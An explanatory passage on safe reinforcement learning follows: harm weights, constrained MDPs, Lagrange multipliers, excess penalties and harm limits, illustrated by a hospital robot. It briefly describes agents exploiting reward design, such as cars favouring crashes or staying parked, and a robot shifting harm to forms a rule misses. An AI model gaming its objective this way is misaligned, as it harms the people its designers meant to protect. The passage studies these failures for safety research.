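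For the second check, Knox and colleagues compared a car that drives well until it crashes halfway with a car that stays parked. They could estimate both scores for nine of the ten rewards, and seven of them gave the crash the higher score. In one of these, written for a roundabout, a car travelling at 5 metres per second gains about 4.9 points every tenth of a second and loses 10 for a collision, so about a fifth of a second of driving offsets the penalty. The car scores 601.5 if it crashes halfway and −50 if it never sets off.

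The third check finds the crash rate at which driving and parking tie. If a share *p* of trips succeed and the rest end in a crash halfway, the break-even point is where

score(parked) = p × score(success) + (1 − p) × score(crash)

One reward function for crossing an intersection gives −0.01 for every 0.2-second step, +1 for arriving and −10 for a collision. A car that stays parked until the 20-second time limit scores −1. A successful crossing takes about four seconds and scores 0.8, and a crash halfway scores −10.1. Driving and parking therefore have the same expected score when the probability of a successful crossing is 0.835, or about five successful crossings per crash. Since each crossing is about 20 metres long, driving scores better than parking as long as the car averages more than 0.11 km per crash.

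The only other reward that passes the second check is for driving in a crowd, and it breaks even at 1.02 km per crash. Even under this reward, the strictest of the nine, a car could break even while crashing 2,000 times as often as Knox and colleagues estimate a drunk 16- or 17-year-old American driver does. By the same arithmetic, the collision penalty in the intersection reward would have to rise from 10 to about 180,000 for its break-even point to match that teenager's crash rate.

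The comparison is rough because the human figures cover only collisions reported to the police, the calculation ignores discounting, which nearly all the papers used, and one of the nine rewards was for a racing video game. But these problems are small compared with a factor of 2,000.

The penalties may be so low because of how researchers chose them. All eight groups that described their design process to Knox and colleagues adjusted the reward until the agent learned to drive acceptably. An agent that is still learning crashes often, so a heavy penalty can teach it never to move. Knox and colleagues suggest fixing the true penalty at a level that would be acceptable on real roads, starting training with a lower one and raising it as the agent improves.

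They also suggest measuring every outcome in money, so that the exchange rate comes from outside the training process. The US Department of Transportation, for example, used a value of $11.6 million per statistical life in 2020. At that rate, a one-in-a-million risk of death costs $11.60.

### Penalising danger before the crash

The penalty per step that made the delivery robot prefer the stairwell to the ward can also make a car drive into an obstacle blocking its way, because the penalties for a long enough wait add up to more than the penalty for a collision. Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Progress and Safety*, designed a driving reward to avoid this. They dropped the penalty for running out of time, though a stationary car is still penalized for being below the desired speed. They also made the collision penalty increase with speed, so that it is twice as large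 at top speed as at almost no speed.

Their main addition is a penalty for danger that has not yet led to a collision. It rises as the car gets too close to other vehicles or obstacles, and part of it depends on the speeds of the car and those around it. The safe distance to a vehicle ahead is calculated for the worst case, in which the other driver brakes as hard as possible while the car keeps accelerating for 0.3 seconds before braking.

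Abouelazm and colleagues trained agents with and without this risk term and tested them at simulated intersections new to the agents. Traffic density is the number of vehicles and obstacles divided by the maximum number.

| Traffic density | Risk term | Arrived | Collided | Left the road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | No | 64.0% | 35.5% | 0.2% |
| 0.5 | Yes | 73.1% | 19.6% | 7.3% |
| 0.75 | No | 45.5% | 53.9% | 0.1% |
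| 0.75 | Yes | 60.6% | 30.5% | 8.9% |
| 1.0 | No | 36.3% | 62.7% | 0.0% |
| 1.0 | Yes | 48.4% | 38.8% | 12.8% |

On average, the collision rate fell by 21 percentage points, or about two fifths, but the agents with the risk term left the road much more often. Counting both kinds of failure, the improvement was between 9 and 15 points.

The penalty for crashing is still lenient relative to the reward for arriving. Arriving in the right position adds 50 points, and a collision at top speed subtracts 50. If a parked car scores zero and we ignore the smaller terms collected along the way, an agent that crashes at top speed on half its trips and succeeds on the rest also averages zero. By this reckoning, an agent that succeeds on 48% of its trips and fails on 52%, as in the heaviest traffic, scores about the same as one that never sets off.

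### When the right weight gives the wrong answer

Suppose the hospital carefully settles on a weight of 6 for its exchange rate, which should make the robot choose Wait over Fast. The robot may still choose Fast because of how the rest of the formula treats harm.

**Discounting.** Suppose Fast takes the robot through a puddle, and 30 steps later a patient slips on the wet track it has left. With a discount factor of 0.99, the harm counts for only 0.99³⁰ = 0.74 of its full value. If the benefit arrives at once, Fast scores

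10 − 6 × 2 × 0.74 = 1.1

which beats the 0 for Wait. Nobody decided that a fall matters less because it happens later. Engineers often choose the discount factor to make learning easier.

A larger penalty can make up for the delay. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) works out how large it has to be for an agent that loses *C* at every step once it has entered an unsafe state. If the agent enters that state at most *H* steps after the point of no return, a safe action always scores better than an unsafe one when

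C > (r_max − r_min)/γᴴ − r_max

where r_max and r_min are the largest and smallest ordinary rewards. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, *C* has to exceed 0.1 for a delay of 10 steps, 1.7 for 100 steps and about 151 for 500 steps. *ROSARL* (2023) has the agent estimate the necessary penalty while it learns, so that designers do not have to set it by hand. Penalties of this kind are meant to put safety ahead of any benefit. For a hospital robot, whose every movement carries some risk, that could mean never moving.

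If the robot looks only 25 steps ahead, it doesn't count the fall at step 30, so Fast scores 10 at any weight.

Because the planner averages harm over possible outcomes, the weight treats a guaranteed bump rated 2 the same as a one-in-a-million chance of a disaster rated 2 million. In practice, the disaster may not count at all, because if the planner simulates each plan 100 times, the disaster has only a 0.01% chance of appearing.

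When the stakes are very high, people tend to avoid risk even if doing so lowers their average outcome. Economists represent this with a concave utility function, a curve that flattens as it rises. *Existence and Finiteness Conditions for Risk-Sensitive Planning* (2012) uses the example U(x) = −0.9999997ˣ, where *x* is the total reward. With this function, a certain 3 million is better than an even chance of 10 million or nothing, although the gamble is worth 5 million on average. Other methods evaluate a plan only by its worst outcomes.

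If an agent adds up harms and benefits, enough small gains can outweigh one grave injury, whatever finite weight it gives to harm. Suppose a plan is certain to cause one patient an injury rated 20 and to save 2,500 other people a short wait, a benefit rated 0.06 each. With a weight of 6 on harm, the injury counts for 120 and the benefits total 150, so the plan beats doing nothing. A weight of 8 would rule the plan out, but only if it helped fewer than 2,667 people.

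Some trade-offs of this kind are widely accepted. Government agencies use the value of a statistical life to weigh money against deaths. But that value is a price for small changes in risk. Someone can accept it for road planning without agreeing that a robot may knowingly injure a patient to save others a minute.

### Keeping harm in a separate channel

When an agent learns from a single signed reward, benefits can cancel harms before the agent chooses an action. *Parallel Reward and Punishment Control in Humans and Robots* (Elfwing and Seymour, 2017) introduced MaxPain, an algorithm that learns about benefits and harms separately by training one value function on the positive part of each reward and another on the negative part.

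The two value functions also make different assumptions about the future. Many standard algorithms assume that the agent will take the best available action at every later step. A robot at the top of a staircase can always turn away, so these algorithms give that spot no negative value, even if falling is worth −10. MaxPain's punishment function assumes the worst action instead. With a discount factor of 0.9, the top of the stairs has a value of −10, the square before it −9 and the one before that −8.1, which gives the agent a reason to keep its distance. Elfwing and Seymour found that MaxPain made early learning much safer in a grid world and in a delayed version of a standard hill-driving task.

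The agent then has to combine what it has learned. It can use a goal-seeking policy for a fixed share of its decisions and a pain-avoiding policy for the rest. If the two have learned independently and have equal shares, the agent takes the goal-seeking policy's top-ranked action at least half the time, however painful it is. Wang and Uchibe (2026), in *Regularized Reward-Punishment Reinforcement Learning*, reduce this problem by letting each policy influence the other during learning, so that the goal-seeking policy gives less probability to actions that the pain-avoiding policy avoids.

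Wang and Uchibe tested the method on a simulated wheeled robot in three mazes, where the goal was worth 5 and each collision −0.5. A standard algorithm with a single reward took the longest routes and had the most collisions. An earlier two-channel method found short routes, but its collision rate varied more in the hardest maze. The new method was more consistent, though it learned more slowly at first. They tuned its settings for these mazes but took the other methods' settings from earlier work, which may have given it an advantage.

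An agent that avoids pain collects little data about it. *Reward-Punishment Reinforcement Learning with Maximum Entropy* (2024) therefore proposes storing experiences typical of pain-seeking behaviour separately and using them to train the punishment values. When Wang and Uchibe tested this in a grid world, the agent learned a clearer map of the dangers, and its reward values hardly changed.

Fatemi and colleagues use two value functions to study the treatment of sepsis. One is based on a reward of −1 for death and the other on a reward of +1 for recovery, with no other rewards and no discounting of the future. The first function therefore estimates the negative of the probability that the patient will die even if doctors make the best possible choices afterwards. A value close to −1 marks a dead end, and doctors can avoid treatments that lead there without knowing which treatment is best.

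In *Balancing safety and efficiency in human decision-making*, Mahajan, Tong and colleagues (2025) asked how much influence a separate punishment channel should have. Their model combines a system that learns from both rewards and punishments with a fear system that learns only about punishment and favours withdrawal. A number ω between 0 and 1 sets the fear system's share of each decision.

In a grid world with a goal worth 1 and painful squares worth −0.1, raising ω to 0.5 reduced the pain during learning but increased the number of steps. At 0.9 the agent neglected the goal and did badly on both measures. Mahajan and colleagues then made ω depend on the agent's recent prediction errors, so that fear is strong in unfamiliar surroundings and weakens with experience. This agent suffered almost as little pain as the one with ω fixed at 0.5 and was much more efficient.

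A fixed fear is also a disadvantage when an agent must go through pain to reach a reward. In a T-shaped maze, the agent could collect 0.1 on the left, or 1 on the right after crossing painful squares that subtracted at least 0.5. The right was slightly better after discounting, and an agent without the fear system went each way about equally often. As the fixed ω increased, agents learned less about the larger reward.

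Mahajan and colleagues also looked for this flexible fear in 28 people, who had to approach or withdraw from virtual jellyfish to avoid painful shocks. A model with a flexible ω fitted their choices and reaction times better than one with a fixed ω, but simpler measures of behaviour showed no significant effect.

Keeping harm separate from benefit until the final choice has practical advantages. Designers can give harm its own discount factor, so that later injuries are discounted less, and they can predict harm pessimistically without doing the same for benefits. They can also inspect an action's predicted harm, which a single total would hide. Knox and colleagues point out that with multi-objective methods, designers can choose the weights after learning, so a hospital could change how it weighs harm against benefit without retraining the robot.

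But the robot can only do one thing at a time, so it has to combine the channels. The shares in MaxPain and the ω in the fear model are also exchange rates, and they are harder to interpret than a harm weight because they apply to tendencies to act rather than amounts of harm. Mahajan and colleagues concede that a single system that is more sensitive to punishment might behave similarly.

### Limiting what a benefit can buy

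With a constant exchange rate, a large enough benefit can buy any amount of harm. Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas (2022), in *Using soft maximin for risk averse multi-objective decision-making*, make harm more expensive as it grows. They apply a curve to each objective before adding the results. In their main version, called SFELLA, a benefit *b* and a harm *h* together score

ln(b + 1) + 1 − eʰ

A harm of 1 then requires a benefit of 4.6 to offset it, a harm of 2 requires 594, and a harm of 3 requires nearly 200 million. Another version, ELA, replaces the logarithm with 1 − e⁻ᵇ, which never reaches 1, so no benefit can offset a harm greater than about 0.69. A third version, SEBA, leaves the benefit as it is and squares the harm.

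For the hospital robot's plans, these rules give:

| Rule | Wait | Careful | Fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm weight of 1 | 0 | 3 | 8 |
| SEBA | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| SFELLA | 0 | −0.1 | −4.0 |
| ELA | 0 | −0.7 | −5.4 |

If the designers also multiply the squared harm in SEBA by 3, Careful scores 1 and Fast scores −2, so the robot chooses Careful. It would not choose Careful at any ordinary harm weight.

These curves are a compromise between adding up objectives and the maximin rule, which judges a plan only by the objective it does worst on. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) describes another, a weighted average that gives the most weight to the objectives the plan does worst on. A parameter α sets how close this average is to maximin.

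Smith and colleagues compared SFELLA with an earlier method that first brings a safety objective up to a threshold and only then pursues the main goal. Under that method, an agent can stop doing anything useful when the risk of crossing the threshold is too high. SFELLA learned faster on three of four tasks and performed equally well after learning. In a simple foraging task, it did about as well as an earlier exponential rule similar to ELA. When Smith and colleagues added a resource that never ran out, SFELLA collected more of it and lost very little of the original resource. All these tests used simple grid worlds.

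The choice of units matters much more with a curve than with a constant weight. If the designers divide every benefit and harm in the hospital table by 10, the robot makes the same choice with a constant weight. But under SFELLA, Fast scores 0.47, Careful 0.23 and Wait 0, so the robot switches from Wait to Fast. Smith and colleagues found SFELLA relatively robust to changes of scale in their tasks, but designers still have to decide how much harm one unit represents.

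The result also depends on what the designers add together before applying the curve. If they combine the savings from the 2,500 short waits into a single benefit of 150, that benefit can outweigh a harm of up to 1.8 under SFELLA. If they treat each person's wait as a separate objective, the same savings can outweigh a harm of up to 5. In both cases, the savings are too small to outweigh the injury, which is rated 20.

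Order also matters for rare disasters. For the one-in-ten chance of an injury that rates 20, applying the curve to the expected harm gives a penalty of 6.4. Applying the curve to each outcome and then averaging gives a penalty of about 48.5 million. Only the second method distinguishes the possible injury from a bump that rates 2 and is certain to happen.

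## When a harm penalty and a harm limit choose the same plan

With an ordinary harm weight, the hospital robot never chooses Careful, the plan most people would want. With a harm limit of 1, it does. The limit rules out Fast, which has a predicted harm of 2, and Careful has the higher benefit of the two remaining plans. Mathematicians have proved that weights and limits are equivalent in a wide class of problems, despite the difference in this example. The proofs assume that the agent can choose between plans at random and that the limit applies only to average harm. A hospital may not want either condition.

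### A harm weight that adjusts itself

A constrained Markov decision process keeps costs separate from the reward and sets a limit for each. If J_R(π) is the expected total reward of a policy π, J_C(π) its expected total cost and *d* the limit, the agent has to

maximise J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

A common method is to combine the reward and the limit in one expression, the Lagrangian:

L(π, λ) = J_R(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d)

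The number λ, which is never negative, is the Lagrange multiplier. For a fixed λ, the term λd is the same for every policy, so the policy with the highest Lagrangian is also the one with the highest reward minus λ times cost. The multiplier is therefore a harm weight, but the designers don't choose it. They choose *d*, and an algorithm adjusts λ after each trial:

new λ = max{0, λ + η × (measured cost − d)}

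where η is a small step size. The weight rises when the agent does more harm than the limit allows and falls when it does less. Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, interpret the multiplier as a memory of how far the agent has fallen short of its requirements.

Suppose the hospital robot uses this rule with a limit of 1, a step size of 0.4 and a starting weight of 0. It begins with Fast, which is 1 over the limit, so the weight rises by 0.4 on each run. After 13 runs the weight is 5.2, which is above the break-even weight of 5, so the robot switches to Wait. Wait is 1 under the limit, so the weight drops to 4.8 and the robot goes back to Fast. From then on it alternates between Fast and Wait and never chooses Careful.

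### A coin toss between Wait and Fast

The alternating robot meets the limit on average. Half its runs have a benefit of 10 and a harm of 2, and the other half have neither, so the averages are a benefit of 5 and a harm of 1. Tossing a fair coin before each run gives the same averages in expectation. Careful also has a harm of 1, but its benefit is only 4, so the coin toss is better if the limit applies to average harm and the robot may choose at random.

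A graph with harm on the horizontal axis and benefit on the vertical axis shows why. Wait is at (0, 0), Fast is at (2, 10), and the straight line between them passes through (1, 5). Careful, at (1, 4), lies just below that line. An agent with a constant harm weight can only choose points on the upper edge of the shape that the plans span, so it never chooses a plan below that edge, such as Careful. The agent can reach any point on the line, including the one directly above Careful, by choosing between Wait and Fast at random with the right odds.

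*Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) points out that an agent never needs to choose at random in an ordinary Markov decision process, but may have to when there are constraints. *Optimal Security Response to Network Intrusions in IT Systems* (2025) cites Eitan Altman's theorem that in a finite problem with one limit, some optimal policy is a random mixture of two deterministic policies, each of which is optimal for some value of the multiplier. For the robot, the two policies are Wait and Fast. More limits may require more mixing, but *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* proves that with *M* limits, some optimal policy uses at most *M* more actions than a deterministic policy.

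The equivalence of weights and limits depends on a quantity called the duality gap. For a given λ, take the highest Lagrangian that any policy can reach. This number is never lower than the best reward within the limit, because a policy that respects the limit has a Lagrangian at least as large as its reward. It is therefore an upper bound, and the duality gap is the distance between the lowest such bound and the best permitted reward. With a limit of 1, the robot's three plans have these Lagrangians:

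- Wait: 0 − λ(0 − 1) = λ
- Careful: 4 − λ(1 − 1) = 4
- Fast: 10 − λ(2 − 1) = 10 − λ

The largest of the three values reaches its minimum, 5, at λ = 5. The best permitted plan has a benefit of 4, so the gap is 1. If the robot may choose its plan by tossing a coin, the best permitted benefit rises to 5 and the gap disappears.

Altman's *Constrained Markov decision processes with total cost criteria* had shown that there is no gap under suitable conditions. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) proved it for problems with continuous states and actions, assuming that rewards are bounded and some policy stays strictly inside every limit. The main step of the proof generalizes the coin toss. If you plot any two policies by their expected reward and costs, every point on the line between them is achieved by some policy, so the upper edge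 has no dents. Neural networks can represent only some policies, but the paper shows that a flexible enough network makes the remaining gap as small as the designers like.

The gap can return if the agent doesn't know exactly how the world works. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives an example in which the agent knows only that a transition probability lies within a range, and has to plan for that uncertainty. The gap is zero only when the range is a single value.

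Even with no gap, the right weight may not tell the agent what to do. At a weight of 5, Wait and Fast both score 0, and so does any coin toss between them, whatever the odds. Nothing in the scores tells the robot to use a fair coin. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues give an example in which this problem is more severe. An agent has to spend at least a third of its time in each of two outer rooms, and as much of the rest as possible in a middle room. From the middle it must go to an outer room, and from an outer room it can either stay or go back. Each step in the middle earns 1, and each step in an outer room earns that room's weight. The outcome depends on the weights:

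- If both are below 1, the agent spends half its time in the middle, which leaves too little for the other two rooms.
- If the larger one is above 1, the agent stays in that room forever.
- If both are exactly 1, every policy earns the same.

The right policy is to choose between the two available moves at random, but no fixed pair of weights makes this the only optimal policy. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues therefore have the agent keep adjusting the weights while it works. They prove that its long-run averages then meet the requirements with probability 1 and that its long-run average reward is close to the best possible. The agent keeps switching policies, as the robot does between Wait and Fast.

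### Average limits and limits on each run

On days when the coin comes up Fast, patients in the corridor face twice the permitted harm. If the robot injures a patient on one of those days, that patient doesn't benefit from the robot having stood still the day before.

However, the standard constraint limits only the average cost. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states that it does not guarantee that every run stays within the limit. Its safety guarantee holds "with high probability", which could easily mislead a reader. The guarantee means that every policy the agent tries during learning will probably have an acceptable *expected* cost, but a single run can still go far over the limit.

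Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, give the example of a policy that has no cost in 90 runs out of 100 and a cost of 100 in the other ten. Its average cost is 10, within a limit of 25, but one run in ten has four times the permitted cost. To find out how common this is, they took policies that five standard algorithms had learned on simulated navigation tasks with a limit of 25, and ran each 100 times. The tenth of runs with the highest costs had an average cost between 4.4 and 18.2 times the limit.

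Most of these policies also exceeded the limit on average, which is the standard measure. The one exception among the nine combinations of algorithm and task averaged 19, but its most harmful runs averaged 139, and its reward was about a ninth of the best algorithms' reward on the same task.

Tetteh and Fleming then tried four stronger kinds of constraint on the navigation tasks, but the reward collapsed before the worst runs came within the limit. On two tasks in which simulated robots had to run without exceeding a speed threshold, several methods brought the worst runs within the limit and kept the reward high. Tetteh and Fleming suggest that this is possible when a policy can reliably produce runs that are both safe and rewarding. In the hospital example, a stricter limit helps if the robot has a plan like Careful, and otherwise mostly makes it wait.

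A stricter requirement applies to every run. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) writes it, apart from discounting, as

P(total cost of a run ≤ d) = 1

An agent that must meet this requirement has to remember how much harm it has already done. *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (Castellano, Min and colleagues, 2021) shows why with a small example. Going left earns a reward but causes one unit of damage and leaves the agent where it was, while going right ends the run. If the limit is three units, the agent should go left three times and then right. Its position is the same before each move, so it cannot tell from position alone when to go right.

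Their solution is a budget, which starts at the limit and falls by one with each unit of damage. They then calculate the smallest budget *k* with which the agent can safely take action *a* in state *s*:

k(s, a) = max over possible next states s′ of [damage + min over a′ of k(s′, a′)]

Here damage is 1 if the move to *s*′ could cause any damage and 0 otherwise. The agent may take an action only if its remaining budget is at least *k*. Every other action has a value of minus infinity, so no reward can make up for it.

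The formula asks whether damage is possible, and ignores how likely it is. A one-in-a-billion chance of a bump uses up as much budget as a certain one. This matters for the hospital robot because its harm figures are averages. Suppose the 1 for Careful stands for a one-in-twenty chance of an injury that rates 20. The same limit of 1 then leads to three different choices:

| What the limit of 1 applies to | Best permitted choice |
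|---|---|
| Average harm over many runs | A coin toss between Wait and Fast |
| Expected harm of the chosen plan | Careful |
| Actual harm in every run | Wait |

### Penalising only the excess

A penalty can reproduce the limit if the designers change its form. An ordinary weight charges for harm from the first unit. Designers can instead charge only for harm above the limit:

score = benefit − κ × max{0, harm − 1}

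Wait then scores 0, Careful scores 4 and Fast scores 10 − κ. The robot chooses Careful whenever κ is greater than 6, so κ = 7 and κ = 7,000 lead to the same choice. No ordinary weight could produce this choice, because an ordinary penalty rises with harm in a straight line, while this one is flat up to the limit and steep beyond it.

According to a theorem in *Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2022), a penalty of this kind has the same solutions as the constraint if κ is at least as large as the Lagrange multiplier. The robot's multiplier is 5. If the robot may toss a coin to choose its plan and the penalty applies to average harm, any κ above 5 makes the fair coin the best choice. Without coin tosses, κ has to exceed 6 to cancel the whole difference in benefit between Fast and Careful.

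Designers who want to rule out the coin toss can apply the penalty to each plan before averaging. With κ = 7, Fast scores 3, so the coin toss averages 1.5 and loses to Careful. If they instead apply the penalty to the average harm of 1, the coin toss has no excess harm and wins with a score of 5.

The sharp corner at the limit is essential. Suppose the robot can vary its speed continuously, and each unit of harm above the limit brings 6 units of benefit. If the penalty is the square of the excess *e*, exceeding the limit changes the score by

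6e − κe²

which is highest at e = 3/κ. The robot exceeds the limit by 0.5 when κ is 6 and by 0.01 when κ is 300, and no finite κ stops it completely. *CSPO* (2026) confirms that smooth penalties typically match a constraint only as the coefficient goes to infinity, and that only certain penalties with a corner do so at a finite value.

Setting κ very high as a precaution causes problems during training. *CSPO* explains that large coefficients make the learning signal noisier and can make the agent too cautious. In Zhang and colleagues' method, the worst-case error from estimating the penalty on recorded trials grows in proportion to κ, so one version of their algorithm starts with a low κ and gradually raises it up to a cap.

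Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Distribution Matching*, use a one-sided penalty to preserve some of a language model's earlier preferences during further training. One setting determines how much of a preference the model should keep, and another how heavily to penalize a shortfall. They stress that the two settings are not interchangeable and that some shortfalls remain when the penalty is finite.

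### The argument against fixed weights

Much of machine learning still relies on fixed weights. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue that this is often the wrong default when a requirement is not negotiable. They object only to adding the harm itself to the objective with a fixed weight, not to penalizing harm above a limit.

Their first argument uses a problem with a single variable *x* between 0 and π/2. The loss, which should be as small as possible, is cos *x*, and the harm is sin *x*. With a harm limit of 0.5, the best choice is x = π/6, where the loss is about 0.87. If the designers instead minimise

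cos x + c sin x

the best *x* is π/2 for any *c* below 1, which does the greatest possible harm, and 0 for any *c* above 1, which does none but has the greatest possible loss. At c = 1 the two tie. The Lagrange multiplier for this limit is about 0.58, but using it as a fixed weight still leads to π/2.

A coin toss would help here as well. Choosing 0 and π/2 with equal probability gives an average harm of 0.5 and an average loss of 0.5, which is lower than 0.87. The example does not contradict the zero duality gap, because Ramirez and colleagues look for a single value of *x*, as someone who trains a neural network usually wants a single network. They found π/6 by adjusting the multiplier during training, but only after adding damping to stop it from swinging back and forth.

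The second argument is that finding a suitable weight takes effort. Designers can't tell from a weight how much harm to expect, so they have to try one, train the system, measure the result and try again. In an example from Ramirez and colleagues, it took seven complete training runs to find a suitable weight for a network that had to work with half of its connections removed. In another test, a classifier had to assign an average probability of at least 70% to one of two classes. None of 20 fixed weights spread over six orders of magnitude came within a percentage point of the target. With adjustable multipliers, 15 of 20 step sizes on the same grid did. The classifier then reached 84% accuracy, compared with 74% for the fixed weight that came closest to the target.

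A finer search might have found a good weight between 1 and 2.15, but the test still shows how narrow the useful range can be. The adjustable multiplier added about 5% to the training time in this test and less than 2% for the network with half its connections removed.

Their third argument concerns accountability. A limit is a public claim that an inspector can check, and anyone who relaxes it has to change the stated number. Lowering a penalty's weight also relaxes the requirement, but it looks like routine tuning. For example, a developer might require a language model to give no unsafe responses, then train it with a weight that allows a few in exchange for more helpfulness, without anyone writing that exchange down.

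This argument is strongest against weights that engineers tune until the system seems to work. A hospital that takes its exchange rate from a published value of a statistical life has also made a claim that outsiders can contest, but it has not said how much harm the robot will do, because that depends on which plans are available.

Ramirez and colleagues discuss five objections:

- **Some harms have no natural threshold.** They accept this, and recommend penalties for preferences and for quantities that are only rough stand-ins for what matters.
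- **Fixed weights are convenient.** They reply that adjustable multipliers work with most of the same software.
- **Fixed weights often work well enough.** This may be true, but an acceptable compromise is still not the same as meeting a requirement.
- **Constrained problems can be hard to solve.** Multipliers can oscillate or diverge, and damping them brings in new settings to tune. They reply that a fixed weight only moves the difficulty into choosing the weight.
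- **A limit that holds in training may fail in use.** They agree, but point out that penalties have the same problem.

The last two objections matter more for a robot than for a classifier, because a robot that breaks its limit in use can hurt someone before anybody corrects it. Both are reasons to test the finished system, whichever method the designers used.

### What a single reward can express

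In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate ask when a single reward per step, depending only on the current state and action, can replace several rewards combined by some rule. They prove that this is possible only if the rule amounts to a weighted sum (Theorem 1). A rule that maximises one reward while keeping another above a threshold therefore has no equivalent single reward of this kind, except in trivial cases, such as when every policy already meets the threshold.

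The theorem is about ranking all policies, including random ones, not just finding the best one. For example, designers could give Careful a reward of 1, Wait 0 and Fast −1, which ranks the three plans correctly for a harm limit of 1. But the fair coin toss between Wait and Fast has an average reward of −0.5, so it ranks below Careful even though it meets the limit on average harm and has a higher benefit than Careful.

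If designers care only about which policy is best, they can make any deterministic policy that depends only on the current state optimal by choosing the right reward. Skalse and Abate consider this too weak a test, because learning algorithms rarely find the best policy in a complicated environment and so the reward must also rank the other policies correctly. The result also gives designers little help, since they would have to know the right policy before writing the reward.

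Despite the theorem, a planner that scores whole candidate plans can use the excess penalty, because it can add up each plan's harm before comparing the total with the limit. An agent that learns from one reward per step cannot do this, because whether the current step's harm is excess depends on what the agent did earlier. The theorem assumes a fixed set of states, though. If the designers add the remaining harm budget to the state, as Castellano and colleagues do, the agent has the information it needs to keep each run within the limit.

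### Limits of zero and strict priorities

If the designers set a limit of zero, which may seem the obvious choice for serious harms, the hospital robot can only wait, because both of its other plans have some expected harm. If they also count harm to the patient upstairs who needs the medicine, Wait has an expected harm too, say 0.5, and no plan is permitted.

When every plan exceeds the limit, the designers need a fallback, such as the least harmful plan. The rule for adjusting the multiplier leads to this plan by itself, because the multiplier keeps rising until harm outweighs almost everything else in the robot's objective and the robot chooses Wait. Ramirez and colleagues note that a multiplier that never stops growing is a useful warning that the agent may be unable to meet the limit.

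A limit of zero also breaks an assumption behind the zero duality gap, which is that some policy causes strictly less harm than the limit allows. No policy can do this when the limit is zero, because harm is never negative. There may then be no finite weight large enough to produce the same plan as the limit. Suppose a robot driving at speed *v* has a benefit of *v* and a harm of v². A limit of zero requires the robot to stop. With a penalty of weight λ, the score v − λv² is highest at v = 1/(2λ), so the robot drives more slowly as the weight increases but doesn't stop at any finite weight.

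Priority ordering has a similar effect. The agent first compares plans by harm and considers benefit only to break ties. Among the robot's three plans, any weight above 5 also puts Wait first. If the robot can choose between plans at random, however, no finite weight reproduces the whole ranking. For example, the fair coin toss has a benefit of 5 and a harm of 1. Choosing Careful 99.9% of the time and otherwise waiting has a benefit of 3.996 and a harm of 0.999, so priority ordering ranks it higher. A weighted score agrees only if the weight is above 1,004, and a smaller difference in harm would require a larger weight. Skalse and Abate prove in general that no single reward expresses a priority ordering, unless the rewards involved are trivial, equivalent or exact opposites.

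Priority ordering causes trouble in practice because ties in predicted harm are rare. A world model might predict a harm of 0.3000 for one plan and 0.3001 for another, and the agent would choose the first even if the second did ten times as much good and the difference in harm was only prediction error. Designers can tell the agent to ignore differences below some threshold, but then they have to choose the threshold.

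A strict rule can also shift harm to forms it does not cover. If the hospital forbids the robot to touch patients, the search discards every plan with contact and picks the most beneficial one left. That plan might be to sound a loud alarm so that people jump out of the way, and someone might fall. This can happen without any intent to evade the rule. A heavy penalty on contact would have the same result. Counting injuries from any cause would close this gap, provided that the world model predicts the fall.

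### Where a limit works better, and where a score does

A limit protects people from having their injuries outweighed. In the earlier example, 2,500 short waits outweighed one patient's serious injury at a harm weight of 6. A harm limit below 20 rules out the plan that injures the patient, however many people would save time. A limit also holds when the agent overestimates benefits. If a faulty model predicts a benefit of 100 for Fast, a robot with a harm penalty chooses it at any weight below 50, but a limit of 1 still rules it out. Castellano and colleagues also point out that an agent has fewer plans to search once it knows which actions are unsafe.

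A score still discourages harm below the limit. Suppose the robot finds a fourth plan, Gentle, with a benefit of 3.9 and a harm of 0.1. With only a limit of 1, it still chooses Careful and does ten times as much harm for an extra benefit of 0.1. With a harm weight of 1, Gentle scores 3.8 and Careful 3, so the robot prefers Gentle to Careful, though Fast scores higher than both. A score can also let the robot hurry in an emergency. If a patient will die without the medicine, the benefit of Fast might be 1,000, but a limit of 1 would still make the robot go slowly. And because a score only ranks the available plans, it never rules them all out.

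Designers can use both a harm penalty and a harm limit. With a limit of 1 and a penalty weight of 1, the robot discards Fast and then chooses Gentle. It still moves slowly in the emergency, so the designers have to decide which harms deserve a limit that no benefit can override.

The AI company Anthropic makes this kind of division in its principles for its language model, Claude. Claude is meant to weigh most potential harms against benefits, considering how probable, severe and reversible each harm is and how many people it affects. The principles also include hard constraints. Honesty in general is not one of them, but Anthropic wants it to work almost like one. Anthropic also tells Claude never to treat an unhelpful response as "an automatically safe choice", because refusing to help has its own downsides. For the hospital robot, this would mean giving Wait a harm above zero.

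## Applying harm limits inside a learned world model

With a harm limit of 1, the hospital robot chooses Careful because its table lists each plan's exact harm. A working robot has no such table, so it has to learn from data how the world responds to its actions and which results count as harm, and then apply the limit to its own predictions. If it underestimates a plan's harm, it may accept a plan that exceeds the limit, and this becomes more likely as it considers more plans.

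### Imagine, discard and refit

*Constrained Cross-Entropy Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wen and Topcu, 2018) adds a harm limit to cross-entropy search. The method samples whole policies, tries each one out without a world model, and refits the sampling distribution to the best. *Constrained Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Robust Cross-Entropy Method* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) applies the idea to action sequences, which the agent tries out in learned models.

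Liu and colleagues' agent learns the dynamics with an ensemble of four or five neural networks that each predict the next state. A separate classifier predicts whether a state breaks a safety rule, such as a ban on touching a vase. Violations are rare in the data, so a classifier could be right almost every time by calling every state safe. To prevent this, the researchers store the unsafe examples separately and cap the ratio of safe to unsafe ones during training.

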